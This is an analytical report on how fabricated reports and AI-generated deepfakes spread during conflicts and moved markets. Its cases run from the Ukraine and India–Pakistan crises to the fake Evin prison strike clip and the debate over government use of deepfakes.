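The denial reversed about half of the rise, some $2.70 a barrel, which is a reasonable but rough estimate of how much the supposed hit had added to the price. The estimate is rough because the United States had begun an operation that day to reopen the strait, and Iran had threatened to attack any foreign force that approached. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, confirmed that Iran then did attack American naval and commercial vessels with cruise missiles, drones and small boats. Iranian drones also hit Fujairah, a fuelling hub in the United Arab Emirates. Brent closed nearly 6% up, above $114 (Roytburg, 2026, *‘You could say the ceasefire has ceased’*), so anyone who bought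 oil on the false report and held it until the evening made money.

That makes the claim hard to classify. No missile had hit a warship, but the broader message that Iran and the United States were shooting at each other again became true within hours, so it was not foolish for traders to keep some of their bets after the denial.

### How the market reactions compare

| False report | Source | Plausibility | Asset | Size of move | Duration |
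|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions at the White House, 2013 | Hacked account of a major news agency | Fairly high for the few minutes before reporters in the building replied | S&P 500 | Down 0.93% | About two minutes down, and as long back up |
| Explosion near the Pentagon, 2023 (with a fabricated picture) | Unofficial accounts, later RT | Low, as no major agency confirmed it | S&P 500 | Down 0.2% to 0.3% | Five to ten minutes |
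| Navy escort for a tanker, 2026 | Energy secretary's own account | High, despite the general's remarks that day | WTI crude | Down about 7% from just before the post | Three-quarters reversed within 40 minutes |
| Missile hit on a US warship, 2026 | Semi-official agency of a country at war | High, with hostilities already likely | Brent crude | Up just over 5% | Half reversed after the denial, then real fighting pushed the price up again |

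The percentages for shares and oil are not directly comparable, because an escort through Hormuz directly affects how much oil reaches buyers, while an explosion in Washington affects most S&P 500 companies only indirectly. Oil was also unusually volatile. According to Roytburg, WTI had swung 36% from peak to trough in the two sessions up to 10 March, the largest such move since April 2020. A 7% dip that week was less remarkable than a 1% dip in the S&P 500 would be on an ordinary afternoon.

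The White House and Pentagon reports make a better comparison, since both described explosions at a famous government building and both moved the same index. The Pentagon report moved it less, even though it included a picture. The source could explain the difference. The 2013 tweet appeared to come from the Associated Press, and many traders would act on an AP bulletin without seeing any evidence, whereas the accounts that spread the Pentagon picture had little authority of their own. The tweet also said that the president was injured, which is worse news than smoke beside the Pentagon. Because the reports differed in several ways, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the image.

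A picture probably helps most when nobody has reason to trust the source. An unknown account that wrote only "explosion at the Pentagon" would have struggled to get noticed, and the picture gave other accounts something to share. It also gave sceptics details to examine, such as the melting fence. The text of the 2013 tweet had no such details, so readers had to wait to hear from someone at the scene.

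None of the four cases combined a convincing fabricated picture with a trusted source. If hackers took over a news agency's account today, they could post such a picture from it.

### Whether video persuades more than text

Unlike real events, experiments can hold the message constant and change only its form. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preprint that first appeared in July 2026 as *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations*, tested four ways of presenting a scenario in a foreign policy survey: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a similar long text without images, and a short text. The researchers registered their design in advance and expected the video to have the strongest effect on emotions and policy preferences.

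The video's effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and marginally weaker than those of the text with images. All three longer versions had stronger effects than the short text on every measure except attentiveness.

The result suggests that detail matters more than moving pictures. It is less reassuring about social media, where a video usually competes with a line or two of text rather than a long article, because the video did have an advantage over short text in the experiment. The experiment also tested video as a survey tool, so it measured how strongly people responded to a scenario, not whether a fake could convince them that something had happened.

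Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, did study deception. In spring 2023 they showed 802 Austrian adults one of four versions of a Facebook post with a video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Each clip lasted at most 25 seconds. The first version was a genuine interview about Christianity in Europe with an accurate caption. The other three had a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine:

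- the genuine interview, unaltered, so that only the caption was false
- a "cheapfake", meaning a crude edit with ordinary tools, which added her real words from other interviews
- a deepfake, for which a voice imitator recorded the false statement and a phone app matched her lips to it

Participants then rated how credible the post was, how far they agreed that she favoured giving preference to Christian refugees, and how much integrity she had. These are the average answers, on scales from 1 to 7:

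| Version | Credibility of the post | Agreement with the false claim | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine video, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine video, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The article prints the deepfake's credibility as 2.37. Its own confidence intervals and overall average imply 2.73, so two digits have probably changed places.)

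The deepfake was clearly the least credible version, yet people who saw it agreed with the false claim more than people who saw the genuine post. The effects on belief were modest, about half a point for the deepfake and three-quarters of a point for the cheapfake, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The false caption alone had no significant effect. Only the deepfake significantly damaged von der Leyen's reputation. The versions made no significant difference to agreement with three other false statements about the European Union and refugees.

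The low credibility score may not hold for newer fakes. Weikmann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people found high-quality deepfakes as credible as authentic video, and a lip-synching app from 2023 is far less capable than 2026 generators. The finding about belief is more likely to last because it does not depend on the fake being good, since people can doubt a clip and still absorb part of its message.

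### From survey participants to traders and officials

These studies apply only loosely to traders. Unlike traders, participants had no money at stake, no deadline and no reason to care what others thought. A trader may sell on a report he doubts because he expects others to believe it, so a low credibility score does not guarantee a small market reaction. Averages are also a poor guide to prices, because a few large or fast traders can move prices while everyone else waits. The content differed too, since von der Leyen's views on refugees are political, while an explosion is a physical event that someone can check for in person.

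Weikmann and colleagues also did not vary the source, which seems to have mattered most in the market cases. A more useful experiment would show professional traders the same false report with and without a picture, from a news agency and from an unknown account, and record their orders over the first two minutes.

Officials also differ from survey participants in that they can ask for a second source, and colleagues usually question their judgement before anyone acts on it. But the finding that doubt and belief can coexist may still apply to them. An intelligence officer who sets aside a dubious clip of a burning warship may be a little readier to believe the next report of an attack. No one has tested this on officials, and a half-point shift among Austrian adults is thin evidence for it.

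## Fabricated statements by leaders and commanders, from Ukraine to India and Pakistan

Twice during the war in Ukraine, hackers broke into real news outlets to release a fabricated statement by a president. The outlets gave both fakes an authority that the Pentagon picture lacked, but officials refuted each of them the same day. When India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, a general's fake admission of losses spread without any hacking because Indian news outlets published it themselves.

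### Two presidents, 2022 and 2023

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers changed the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24 to carry a message in President Volodymyr Zelensky's name that urged Ukrainians to give up their weapons and claimed he had fled Kyiv, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022). The channel said the hackers had also broken into a news website, Today, in a statement quoted in Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022). A deepfake video of Zelensky with a similar message appeared online the same day. Judging by the metadata, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel posted the file two hours after it was created. The message then spread on VKontakte, a Russian social network.

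Zelensky quickly filmed a short reply calling the messages a childish provocation. Ukrainians mocked the video's poor picture and sound. Some Russian commenters came closest to believing it, guessing that Zelensky had posted it in desperation and then changed his mind. There is no sign that any Ukrainian soldier obeyed it. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, told Fortune (2022) that the fake was unconvincing and that Zelensky could reply fast. The Ukrainian government had also warned before the invasion that Russia might release exactly this kind of video, according to *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2023).

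The fake address attributed to President Vladimir Putin on 5 June 2023 was much closer to a false crisis signal, because it announced an attack. Hackers broadcast it on radio stations in Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov, three Russian regions near the front, and Semafor reported that it also ran on television. The voice was probably synthetic, according to The Moscow Times' *Radio Waves Air Fake Putin 'State of Emergency' Address* (2023). The address claimed that Ukrainian troops had invaded three border regions at four that morning, that martial law was in force there and that Putin would sign a general mobilisation order the same day. It also told residents to evacuate deeper into Russia. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian radio stations broadcast panicky announcement by Putin* (2023) gives the text.

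Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the hack that day and said the authorities had regained control. One of the stations, Radio Mir, said the intrusion lasted about 40 minutes, according to DW's *Russian TV and radio stations hacked with fake Putin message* (2023). Nobody seems to have counted how many listeners believed the address. They had some reason to believe it, since shelling had resumed in Belgorod, Moscow had accused Ukrainian troops of a raid there, and people had been leaving the border area for days. A family that packed a car that afternoon may therefore have been reacting to those events and not to the radio. Army officers had less reason to believe the address, because a real mobilisation order would have reached them through their own chain of command.

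### The general who "admitted" losing two jets

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir, and Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. Drone, missile and artillery attacks continued until a ceasefire on 10 May. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) puts the combined death toll at under 200.

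On 8 May a video of Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, began to spread on X and WhatsApp. In it, he appeared to tell reporters, in a mix of English and Urdu, that he regretted the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets "during active duty". At his real briefing that day, he had announced that Pakistan had shot down 25 Indian drones.

Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, recorded what four news outlets did with the clip. News18 Bangla broadcast part of it as official confirmation and later took the video down. The Statesman and the Free Press Journal published articles that have since disappeared. The Times of India replaced the headline and text of its report, but the web address still contained the original headline. Unconfirmed reports that India had shot down two Pakistani jets were already circulating, so the fake gave editors the confirmation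 they were waiting for, apparently from the officer responsible for providing it.

Fact-checkers exposed the video in several ways:

- **The footage.** Alt News searched the web for matching frames and found a press conference that Chaudhry had given on 27 December 2024. The same journalists sat in the same order in the same clothes.
- **The voice.** A detector, software that estimates how likely it is that a file was made or altered with AI, gave the sound a 99% score. Chatterjee, in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, used a second detector, which found only a 2% match with a live human voice.
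- **The lips.** Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who had also examined the Pentagon picture, told Chatterjee that the mouth and the sound were clearly out of step. He concluded that someone had altered a real video to fit an AI-generated voice.
- **The accent.** Nighat Dad, who founded Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, thought the lip movements nearly perfect. In Hogan (2025), in *Misinformation war rages online amid India-Pakistan tensions*, she says that only the dialect of Urdu and some typically Indian mispronunciations gave it away.

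The detector scored the audio at 99% but the video at only 3%. This fits Farid's explanation, since most of each frame was genuine. A newsroom that tested only the video might therefore have accepted the clip as real. Anyone who knew Pakistani Urdu well could have spotted the problem faster from the accent. The accent suggests that the maker was Indian but doesn't prove it, because a voice model trained mainly on Indian speakers could make the same mistakes.

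Fact-checkers disagree about where the footage came from. *FACT CHECK*, from the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, describes the video as real footage of the 8 May news conference with a fabricated passage spliced in. It cites a jump in the sound and a shot of the crowd that covers the join. The evidence that the footage dates from December 2024 is stronger, because Alt News published matching frames and Chatterjee independently found the same source. The crowd shot may be the one that Alt News matched to the older event. But more than one version of the clip was circulating, so the Tribune may have examined a different edit.

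Proving that the admission was fake did not settle whether Pakistan had lost any aircraft. Pakistan denied losing any, and India claimed to have shot some down but offered little evidence. India did not confirm its own losses until about three weeks after the ceasefire.

### Reach on X, and the port that did not burn

*Missiles and misinformation* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tracked false claims on X from 6 to 11 May. The most viewed post of the Chaudhry video had 824,800 views by 14 May, and the next had 365,000. Both came from verified accounts, and neither received a Community Note, a short correction that X users write and rate. But a deepfake of Donald Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan", posted before the fighting began, got one in less than a day. ISD suggests that users found it harder to tell whether the Chaudhry video was real because he is less well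 known.

A false claim that involved no deepfake was more successful. On the evening of 8 May, a Hindu nationalist account announced that the whole port of Karachi, Pakistan's largest city, was in ashes. The post drew two million views and never received a note. Another account illustrated the claim with footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia and drew 2.9 million views. At least ten Indian news channels then reported an attack on the port based on such posts. On 9 May, the port's own X account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike. The port blamed the post on a hack, but for a time even readers who checked an official source would have found the false claim confirmed.

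Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, collected 1,200 posts from several platforms for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in Washington. They found recycled footage to be the most common technique on both sides. Of the 437 posts they examined on X, only 73 carried a Community Note. Their view counts and ISD's allow a rough comparison:

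| Type | False claim | Views of one post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | An Indian strike has ruined Rawalpindi's cricket stadium | 9.6 million | Khan and colleagues |
| Deepfake | Pakistan's spokesman admits losing two jets | 824,800 | ISD |
| Miscaptioned footage | The Philadelphia crash is the attack on Karachi port | 2.9 million | ISD |
| Miscaptioned footage | A flight simulator shows Pakistani jets shot down over India | 2.2 million | Khan and colleagues |
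| Text | Karachi port is in ashes | 2 million | ISD |

An AI-generated picture of the stadium reached more people than anything else in the table, but it was an exception. The posts in the table were also hand-picked, their counts come from different days, and a view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen.

Television rumour is harder to count and may have mattered more. On 9 May the Hindi channel Times Now Navbharat announced that Indian forces had entered Pakistan, while the anchor clapped. Other channels reported a coup in Pakistan or the capture of Islamabad. These reports were all false, and none required a fabricated image. Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* notes that almost half of Indians who are online get news from television, and that the real audience is larger because the survey underrepresents older and rural people. Jency Jacob, who edits the fact-checking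 site BOOM, thought the channels were frustrated that the government was telling them so little. Twice that month, Aaj Tak, one of the largest Hindi channels, showed old footage from other conflicts as live Indian operations, according to Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026).

Some of these reports did lasting harm. After cross-border shelling killed Qari Mohammad Iqbal, a teacher, in the Indian district of Poonch, several channels called him a terrorist from Pakistan. The local police rejected the story, and his family has sued for 50 million rupees (just over $500,000).

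### Deepfakes of Indian commanders after the ceasefire

The fake admissions continued after the fighting stopped, now mostly aimed at India. On 9 August, India's air force chief claimed that his forces had shot down six Pakistani aircraft in May. Two days later, a fake video showed the army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, admitting that India had lost six jets and 250 soldiers. It drew 140,700 views on one X account, and a former Pakistani provincial minister shared it.

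Most of that clip was genuine. The fact-checking project iVerify Pakistan, whose report Dawn republished, found that someone had altered only the part between the 20th and 25th seconds. In that part, the speech sped up and the lips no longer matched the words. In the full recording, Dwivedi went straight from the sentence before the insertion to the one after it. Altering so little leaves viewers few errors to notice, but it makes the fake easy to refute once someone finds the original speech.

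By December 2025 BOOM had published more than 30 fact-checks of synthetic media since the conflict. BOOM's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era* describes a cluster of X accounts that repeatedly targeted the heads of India's army, navy and air force. X's own data placed the accounts in Pakistan, though some posed as Indians, and the central accounts deleted their posts from time to time. The pattern looks organised, but BOOM does not show that the Pakistani state ran it. In November, within hours of an Indian pilot dying in a crash at the Dubai Air Show, a fake clip showed the air force chief scolding his government for buying Indian-made jets.

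Pamposh Raina, who heads a unit in India that analyses deepfakes, said her team came to expect a manipulated version whenever one of these officers spoke. The officers had appeared in public more often since May, which gave fakers more material. Some cloned voices used Urdu words, and the AI distorted insignia and name tags on the uniforms. The practice has since spread to other conflicts. The Quint found Pakistan-based accounts presenting AI clips of Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his defence minister as proof that India had sided with Israel against Iran.

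### Whether any of it changed a military decision

Khan and colleagues assert that online falsehoods "fed into real-world escalation". One of them, Khan (2025), goes further in *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*, where she argues that repeated falsehoods embolden military responses and close off diplomatic exits. She describes a loop in which a newsroom broadcasts a claim from X, and the claim then returns to X with the newsroom's authority. The examples support the loop but not the effect on the two armies, because a collection of posts can show what circulated but not what ministers and generals read or why they acted. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, a study for the Digital Rights Foundation, that they did not set out to measure even the direct effect on public opinion.

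The order of events also suggests that fakes did not drive a rush to war. According to the Stimson Center's account, the question in India after the Pahalgam killings was what form an attack on Pakistan would take, not whether it would happen. India struck on 7 May, a day before the Chaudhry video and the Karachi claim appeared. Both governments then tried to calibrate their moves, although each sometimes surprised the other.

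For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from the two countries. She concludes that perceptions drove the escalation more than objective conditions did. The perceptions she stresses are each side's view of who was behind the Pahalgam attack and a shared belief that they could fight a limited conventional conflict without it turning nuclear, neither of which depended on a fake video. On 10 May the two militaries agreed a ceasefire over their hotline, while Indian television channels were still celebrating conquests that had not happened.

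The content of the fakes gave commanders little to act on. Pakistan's generals knew how many jets they had and what their spokesman had said, and the Indian air force had its own information about what it had hit. Pakistan's navy could check Karachi port directly.

Senior politicians were less careful in public. An Indian cabinet minister, Kiren Rijiju, shared a report of the supposed attack on Karachi that used a picture from a 2023 naval drill. Pakistan's defence minister told CNN that the evidence for downed Indian jets was "all over social media". International Policy Digest links that remark to a clip from a video game, but he seems to have meant posts in general. The Stimson Center found support for the loss of up to four Indian aircraft, so his claim, made after the event, was at least partly true, although he cited poor evidence for it.

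The effects on the public are better documented. False reports of strikes briefly frightened people in Karachi and Peshawar, some of whom later posted videos of themselves calmly drinking tea. In Jammu, on the Indian side, WhatsApp messages urged people to hoard food and fuel that were not in short supply. In *A Live-Streamed Crisis*, Neog, who directs a security think tank in India, recalls a friend in Jammu texting in a panic during a blackout. Neog calls deepfakes a prominent disruptor of the crisis but sees no evidence that the governments lost control of information. When the ceasefire came, Indians who had expected total victory turned on the foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, and his daughter, and he locked his X account. In a longer war, such anger could make a government slower to stop fighting. In this one it came too late to affect that decision, and the records that might show whether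 officials had feared it beforehand are not public.

### Genuine recordings that people call fake

Twomey and colleagues analysed 1,231 tweets about deepfakes from the first months of the war in Ukraine. They found 60 that labelled real media as fake and 11 that correctly identified a deepfake. Their search required the word "deepfake", so it would have missed most people who believed a false video. It also left out tweets in Ukrainian and Russian.

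Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examines how people there reacted to a deepfake and to a genuine recording that a politician called fake. The deepfake was an audio clip that the broadcaster Jonny Gould posted in March 2024, in which the army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order an attack on civilians. Among 106 of the most-liked comments, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post and 9.4% expressed trust.

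Only 10.3% of the reasons that Mohamed recorded for distrusting the post had to do with AI or fabrication, so the distrust is weak evidence of good judgement. The largest group, 37%, concerned Gould's reputation or motives. In another 16.4%, commenters were deceived despite their distrust. They accepted the recording as real and objected only to Gould's interpretation, for example by arguing that the army had good reason to occupy the houses.

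The genuine recording, leaked in the summer of 2023, embarrassed the politician Mubarak Ardol, who said that his opponents had made it with AI. His attempt to exploit the liar's dividend failed, with 91.4% of 105 comments rejecting his explanation and 1.9% accepting it. Some commenters considered him a liar. Many others thought that AI could not yet imitate overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes, an argument that was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now.

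Mohamed concludes that political loyalty and the reputation of the source mattered more than skill at detecting fakes. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from one post of each kind, on one platform, and from people who chose to comment. Mohamed also had to infer their beliefs from remarks that were often about something else. A third episode also suggests this conclusion, however. Someone made a fake recording of the paramilitary leader Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, plotting with civilian politicians, and openly said it was AI-generated. Others later shared it as authentic, and Sudan's national television broadcast it.

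Hemedti also faced doubts about real videos of himself. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that he was dead and that AI had produced every later sign of life. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, later surveyed people about the rumour. Of the 378 who had seen a video of him since, 52.6% believed it was real, while the rest distrusted it or were unsure. Zelensky had discredited his fake surrender with one short video, but his audience was expecting the fake and wanted to believe him. Many Sudanese, by contrast, wanted Hemedti dead, and about a third of the 557 people who answered a question about their feelings said the news of his death had made them happy.

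## The fabricated video of the Evin prison strike, June 2025

On 23 June 2025, near the end of a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. While the bombs were apparently still falling, an anonymous account on X posted a six-second clip of the prison gate exploding. The attack did destroy the main entrance, but the clip was very probably AI-generated. Israel's foreign minister shared it. The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used it in their coverage and later removed it.

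### An hour in Tehran

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025) places the strikes between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. Tehran time, based on satellite images, heat readings, witness accounts and the first online posts. The times of the X posts come from Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), in the Citizen Lab investigation *We Say You Want a Revolution*. They gave the name PRISONBREAK to the network of more than 50 accounts behind the clip.

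- **11:52** A network account, @kavehhhame, mentions an explosion at the prison. The post has no video.
- **12:05** Another, @KarNiloufar, posts the clip. The exact time is 12:05:43.
- **12:06** Someone outside the network posts the earliest apparently genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers could find on X.
- **12:09** A network account claims to have heard the explosions. A separate account, @TelAviv_Tehran, posts an AI-generated video of the prison burning.
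- **12:36** The network starts urging people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates.
- **About 1:05** Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, posts the clip.
- **1:21** The defence minister, Israel Katz, confirms on X that Israel has struck Evin.

Some later reports, including International Business Times' *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims*, put the clip at 11:52, confusing it with the earlier post. This mistake understates the time available to make the clip after the first strike, giving 35 minutes instead of 49. The attack may also have ended by 12:05, since Amnesty International, which the Citizen Lab cites too, put the strikes between 11 a.m. and noon.

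The appeals to storm the prison failed. Most drew almost no response, although one with a second video got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. Anyone who had obeyed would have been in danger. The posts said the area was safe, but the next day Iranian police said they had disposed of two unexploded missiles on the site, according to Human Rights Watch.

### Why newsrooms believed it

The strike was real. Israel announced it, and Iran's judiciary later confirmed it. The gate in the clip also matched genuine pictures of the entrance. The clip was grainy and black-and-white, like security camera footage, so viewers had no reason to expect a sharp image. DW notes that the poor quality and lack of colour also made it harder to find the source with a reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures online.

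Sa'ar's post gave the clip a source that journalists could name. The Independent's *Israel strikes Iran’s notorious Evin prison and blows door off its hinges* presented it as "the moment" of the strike and credited his account. His caption accused Iran of targeting civilians and ended with "Viva la libertad, carajo!", a Spanish slogan meaning roughly "long live freedom, damn it", but it did not describe the footage. Journalists reasonably assumed that a member of the government that had ordered the strike would know what it looked like, but Sa'ar may have picked up a video already circulating.

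### The shrubs by the gate

BBC Persian called the clip fabricated, and several fact-checkers reached the same conclusion within days. DW found a matching photograph of the gate in a Persian-language Voice of America article from May 2023. In both the photograph and the clip, the same tiles were missing from the wall and the same bare shrubs stood in the lower right corner. The tiles alone prove little, since they may have gone unrepaired for two years, but the bare shrubs are much better evidence because pictures of the real damage in June showed trees and bushes in full leaf.

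Hany Farid, who had also examined the Pentagon picture and the Chaudhry video, said that heavy compression made the file hard to analyse. He thought it more likely than not that someone had used an image-to-video generator to animate the old photograph. CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* also reports an incorrect sign above the door and inconsistencies in the explosion.

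Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the picture of the gate to a 2021 article, two years older than the one DW found. Both articles long predate the strike, so the conclusion is the same. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which the human rights group WITNESS runs to examine suspected fakes, also judged the clip likely to be AI-generated. Nobody has published the original file or a confession, so the evidence of fabrication is the matching photograph and the visible flaws. This evidence is strong because a camera filming in June could not have recorded a winter scene from years before.

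### A true event and a false record

Even after the strike was confirmed, an editor trying to verify the footage needed to know who had filmed it, from where, and how it had reached @KarNiloufar. The fact-checks that debunked the Pentagon picture would not have helped here, because a reporter sent to the prison gate would have found it in ruins.

The clip also misrepresented the attack by showing a single clean blast at an entrance, as if to free the prisoners. Human Rights Watch identified eight apparent impact sites across the compound. The strikes came during visiting hours and damaged the visitation hall, the medical clinic and several sections that held prisoners. Iranian officials counted 80 dead, including prisoners, relatives, staff and a five-year-old boy. Human Rights Watch found no evident military target and called the attack an apparent war crime. The Carnegie Endowment also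 contrasts the clean strike in the video with the deaths in the real attack.

Establishing what had happened took far longer than fabricating the video. Human Rights Watch interviewed 22 people, matched photographs and videos to particular buildings, and published its findings more than seven weeks after the strike. It declined to say whether the attack had caused all the visible damage where footage had emerged only after workers began clearing rubble. News organisations can't wait that long, but they can report a confirmed strike without showing an unconfirmed video of it. False footage of real strikes caused the same problem on a larger scale in the Iran war of 2026.

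### Did the makers know in advance?

Fittarelli and colleagues at Citizen Lab argue that the clip's timing suggests an operation planned in advance and synchronised with the bombing. The clip alone is fairly weak evidence for this. Someone who heard the first explosion at 11:17 had 49 minutes to find an old photograph of the gate, animate it and post the result. Even the open models that Shykula and colleagues tested could make a clip of about that length in under 49 minutes. The gate was also an obvious guess for what the bombs had hit, because it is the part of the prison that people outside can photograph. Fittarelli and colleagues concede that a professional group could have worked that fast without advance warning, though they think it unlikely.

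The second video is less likely to have been improvised. It combined AI-generated imagery with apparently real footage of guards abusing prisoners, showed signs of professional editing, and appeared within an hour of the last strike. The network had also urged Iranians on the three previous evenings to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight o'clock, so an attack on a hated prison would fit its existing campaign.

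The Star's *A war beyond the bombs* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that Persian-language posts foreshadowed the strike hours beforehand and urged Iranians to free the inmates. These posts may be better evidence of foreknowledge than the video, because someone working fast could have made the video after the first bomb fell, while referring to the attack beforehand took inside knowledge or a lucky guess. If the people behind the video also wrote the posts, the case for foreknowledge is strong. However, the earliest mention of an explosion that the Citizen Lab found from the network itself came 35 minutes after the bombing began.

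### From fake accounts to a suspected government

The investigation began when Darren Linvill of Clemson University found 37 accounts that behaved alike. The researchers first had to establish that the accounts were an organised operation and not a crowd of angry Iranians. All but one of the 53 accounts they eventually listed dated from 2023, yet 99.5% of the posts came after the start of January 2025. About half the accounts had registered with the same obscure email domain. At least three-quarters of the posts came from X's web version, although most people use the phone app. Posting followed working hours in the Middle East, and most profile pictures hid the person's face. From this the team concluded with high confidence that the network was coordinated and fake.

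Finding out who ran it was harder. Fittarelli and colleagues used a method from intelligence work, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst checks every piece of evidence against every explanation and looks above all for facts that count against one of them. They compared three possible culprits:

| Evidence | Israel or its contractor | United States | Another government |
|---|---|---|---|
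| Prior knowledge of Israeli strikes | fits | unclear | conflicts |
| Posts synchronised with Israeli strikes | fits | unclear | conflicts |
| Professional use of AI video | fits | fits | fits |
| Consistent use of Persian | fits | fits | fits |
| Calls for an uprising | fits | fits | unclear |
| Coordination with a pro-Israel account | fits | unclear | conflicts |
| Activity from the day before Trump's inauguration | fits | unclear | unclear |
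| Middle Eastern working hours | fits | unclear | fits for some |
| Similarity to campaigns attributed to Israel | fits | conflicts | conflicts |
| Sa'ar's use of the clip | fits | unclear | conflicts |

The researchers rated Israeli responsibility as highly likely, American responsibility as medium-high and that of any other government as low. These ratings are better read as a ranking than as ordinary probabilities, since "high" and "medium-high" would add up to more than 100%. The researchers said they could not attribute the network conclusively, partly because X withholds account data that might settle the question.

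The ten rows provide less evidence than ten independent clues would. The first two both depend on the argument about timing, and AI skills and fluent Persian don't help identify the culprit because they fit every suspect. Sa'ar's post is also weak evidence, because the BBC and the New York Times used the clip too and had no part in making it. The link with @TelAviv_Tehran, an account with an openly AI-generated presenter, is stronger evidence. The researchers were able to examine 83 of the accounts that reposted one of its messages. Seventy looked like accounts that sell engagement, and all seventy had also promoted PRISONBREAK. But the researchers had only medium confidence that @TelAviv_Tehran and PRISONBREAK were coordinated, and the same overlap could occur if both had separately bought engagement from the same seller.

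The investigation's written analysis describes Sa'ar's post, the pro-Israel account and the working hours as inconsistent with the American hypothesis, but its table marks all three as unclear. The investigation also compares only governments, although a well-funded Iranian exile group would have had the language, the motive and perhaps the skills. The evidence against such a group is mostly the network's foreknowledge of the strike, which is disputed. An Israeli agency or contractor remains the best explanation, but this is a judgement about likelihood. Headlines that call the network "Israeli-backed" without qualification go further than the investigation did.

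In June, CBS News reported that neither Israeli nor Iranian officials had commented on whether the clip was authentic. Sa'ar had not retracted his post when the Citizen Lab published its findings in October. *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran* reports that the Israeli embassy in Washington did not immediately respond when CyberScoop asked about the findings.

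### Whether democracies should make deepfakes

Other states had already used the technology. In December 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards hijacked streaming services in the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Canada to show a deepfake newscast about Gaza, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*. US Special Operations Command has reportedly considered using deepfakes. The 2023 Brookings brief predicted that security officials in democracies would be tempted to use them and proposed a code of conduct.

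Two of its authors took the question further the next year in *Government Use of Deepfakes*, a paper by Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The three put five invented scenarios to six people with experience of defence and technology, including retired generals, a former intelligence chief and a former White House lawyer. In one scenario, a government fakes a video to discredit a ruler who is planning genocide. The paper concludes that democracies should generally not use deepfakes but allows rare exceptions. It lists seven things for officials to consider beforehand: whether the fake would work, who would see it, whom it might harm, whether it is legal, whom it depicts, what it is for and whether anyone could trace it.

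Credibility is the main reason for restraint. If a government is caught lying with one video, people may doubt its next genuine warning, and its enemies can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (2024) adds that deepfakes are usually exposed, because fact-checkers find them, an official boasts about them or later software detects them. The maker also can't choose who sees the video. "You can't control it," said a retired American officer interviewed for the paper. All six interviewees opposed deceiving a government's own population, yet the Evin clip, captioned in Persian for Iranians, reached readers of the New York Times within hours.

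Some interviewees would make an exception in an emergency, accepting a deepfake to prevent imminent mass killing or to respond to an enemy's deepfakes. One business leader wanted a policy of no first use. Fakes that depict something true also had some support. The paper's example is a fake image of a burial pit in a country where mass killing is well documented but anyone who filmed it would be killed. A retired general from outside the United States thought a fake video was justified if it was based on the truth and prevented something worse.

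The Evin clip tests that last argument because it also depicted a real event, but it fails the other conditions. Genuine video appeared about a minute later, so no one needed a substitute, and the fake misrepresented the attack by leaving out nearly everything the bombs hit. The paper had already covered this difficulty and a worse one, that exposing a fake burial pit might convince people that the real pits don't exist. Its safer alternative is to label the video openly as a reconstruction, as documentary makers do. A labeled video would keep most of its value as an illustration but could not serve as a deception, which is presumably why a covert operation would not label it.

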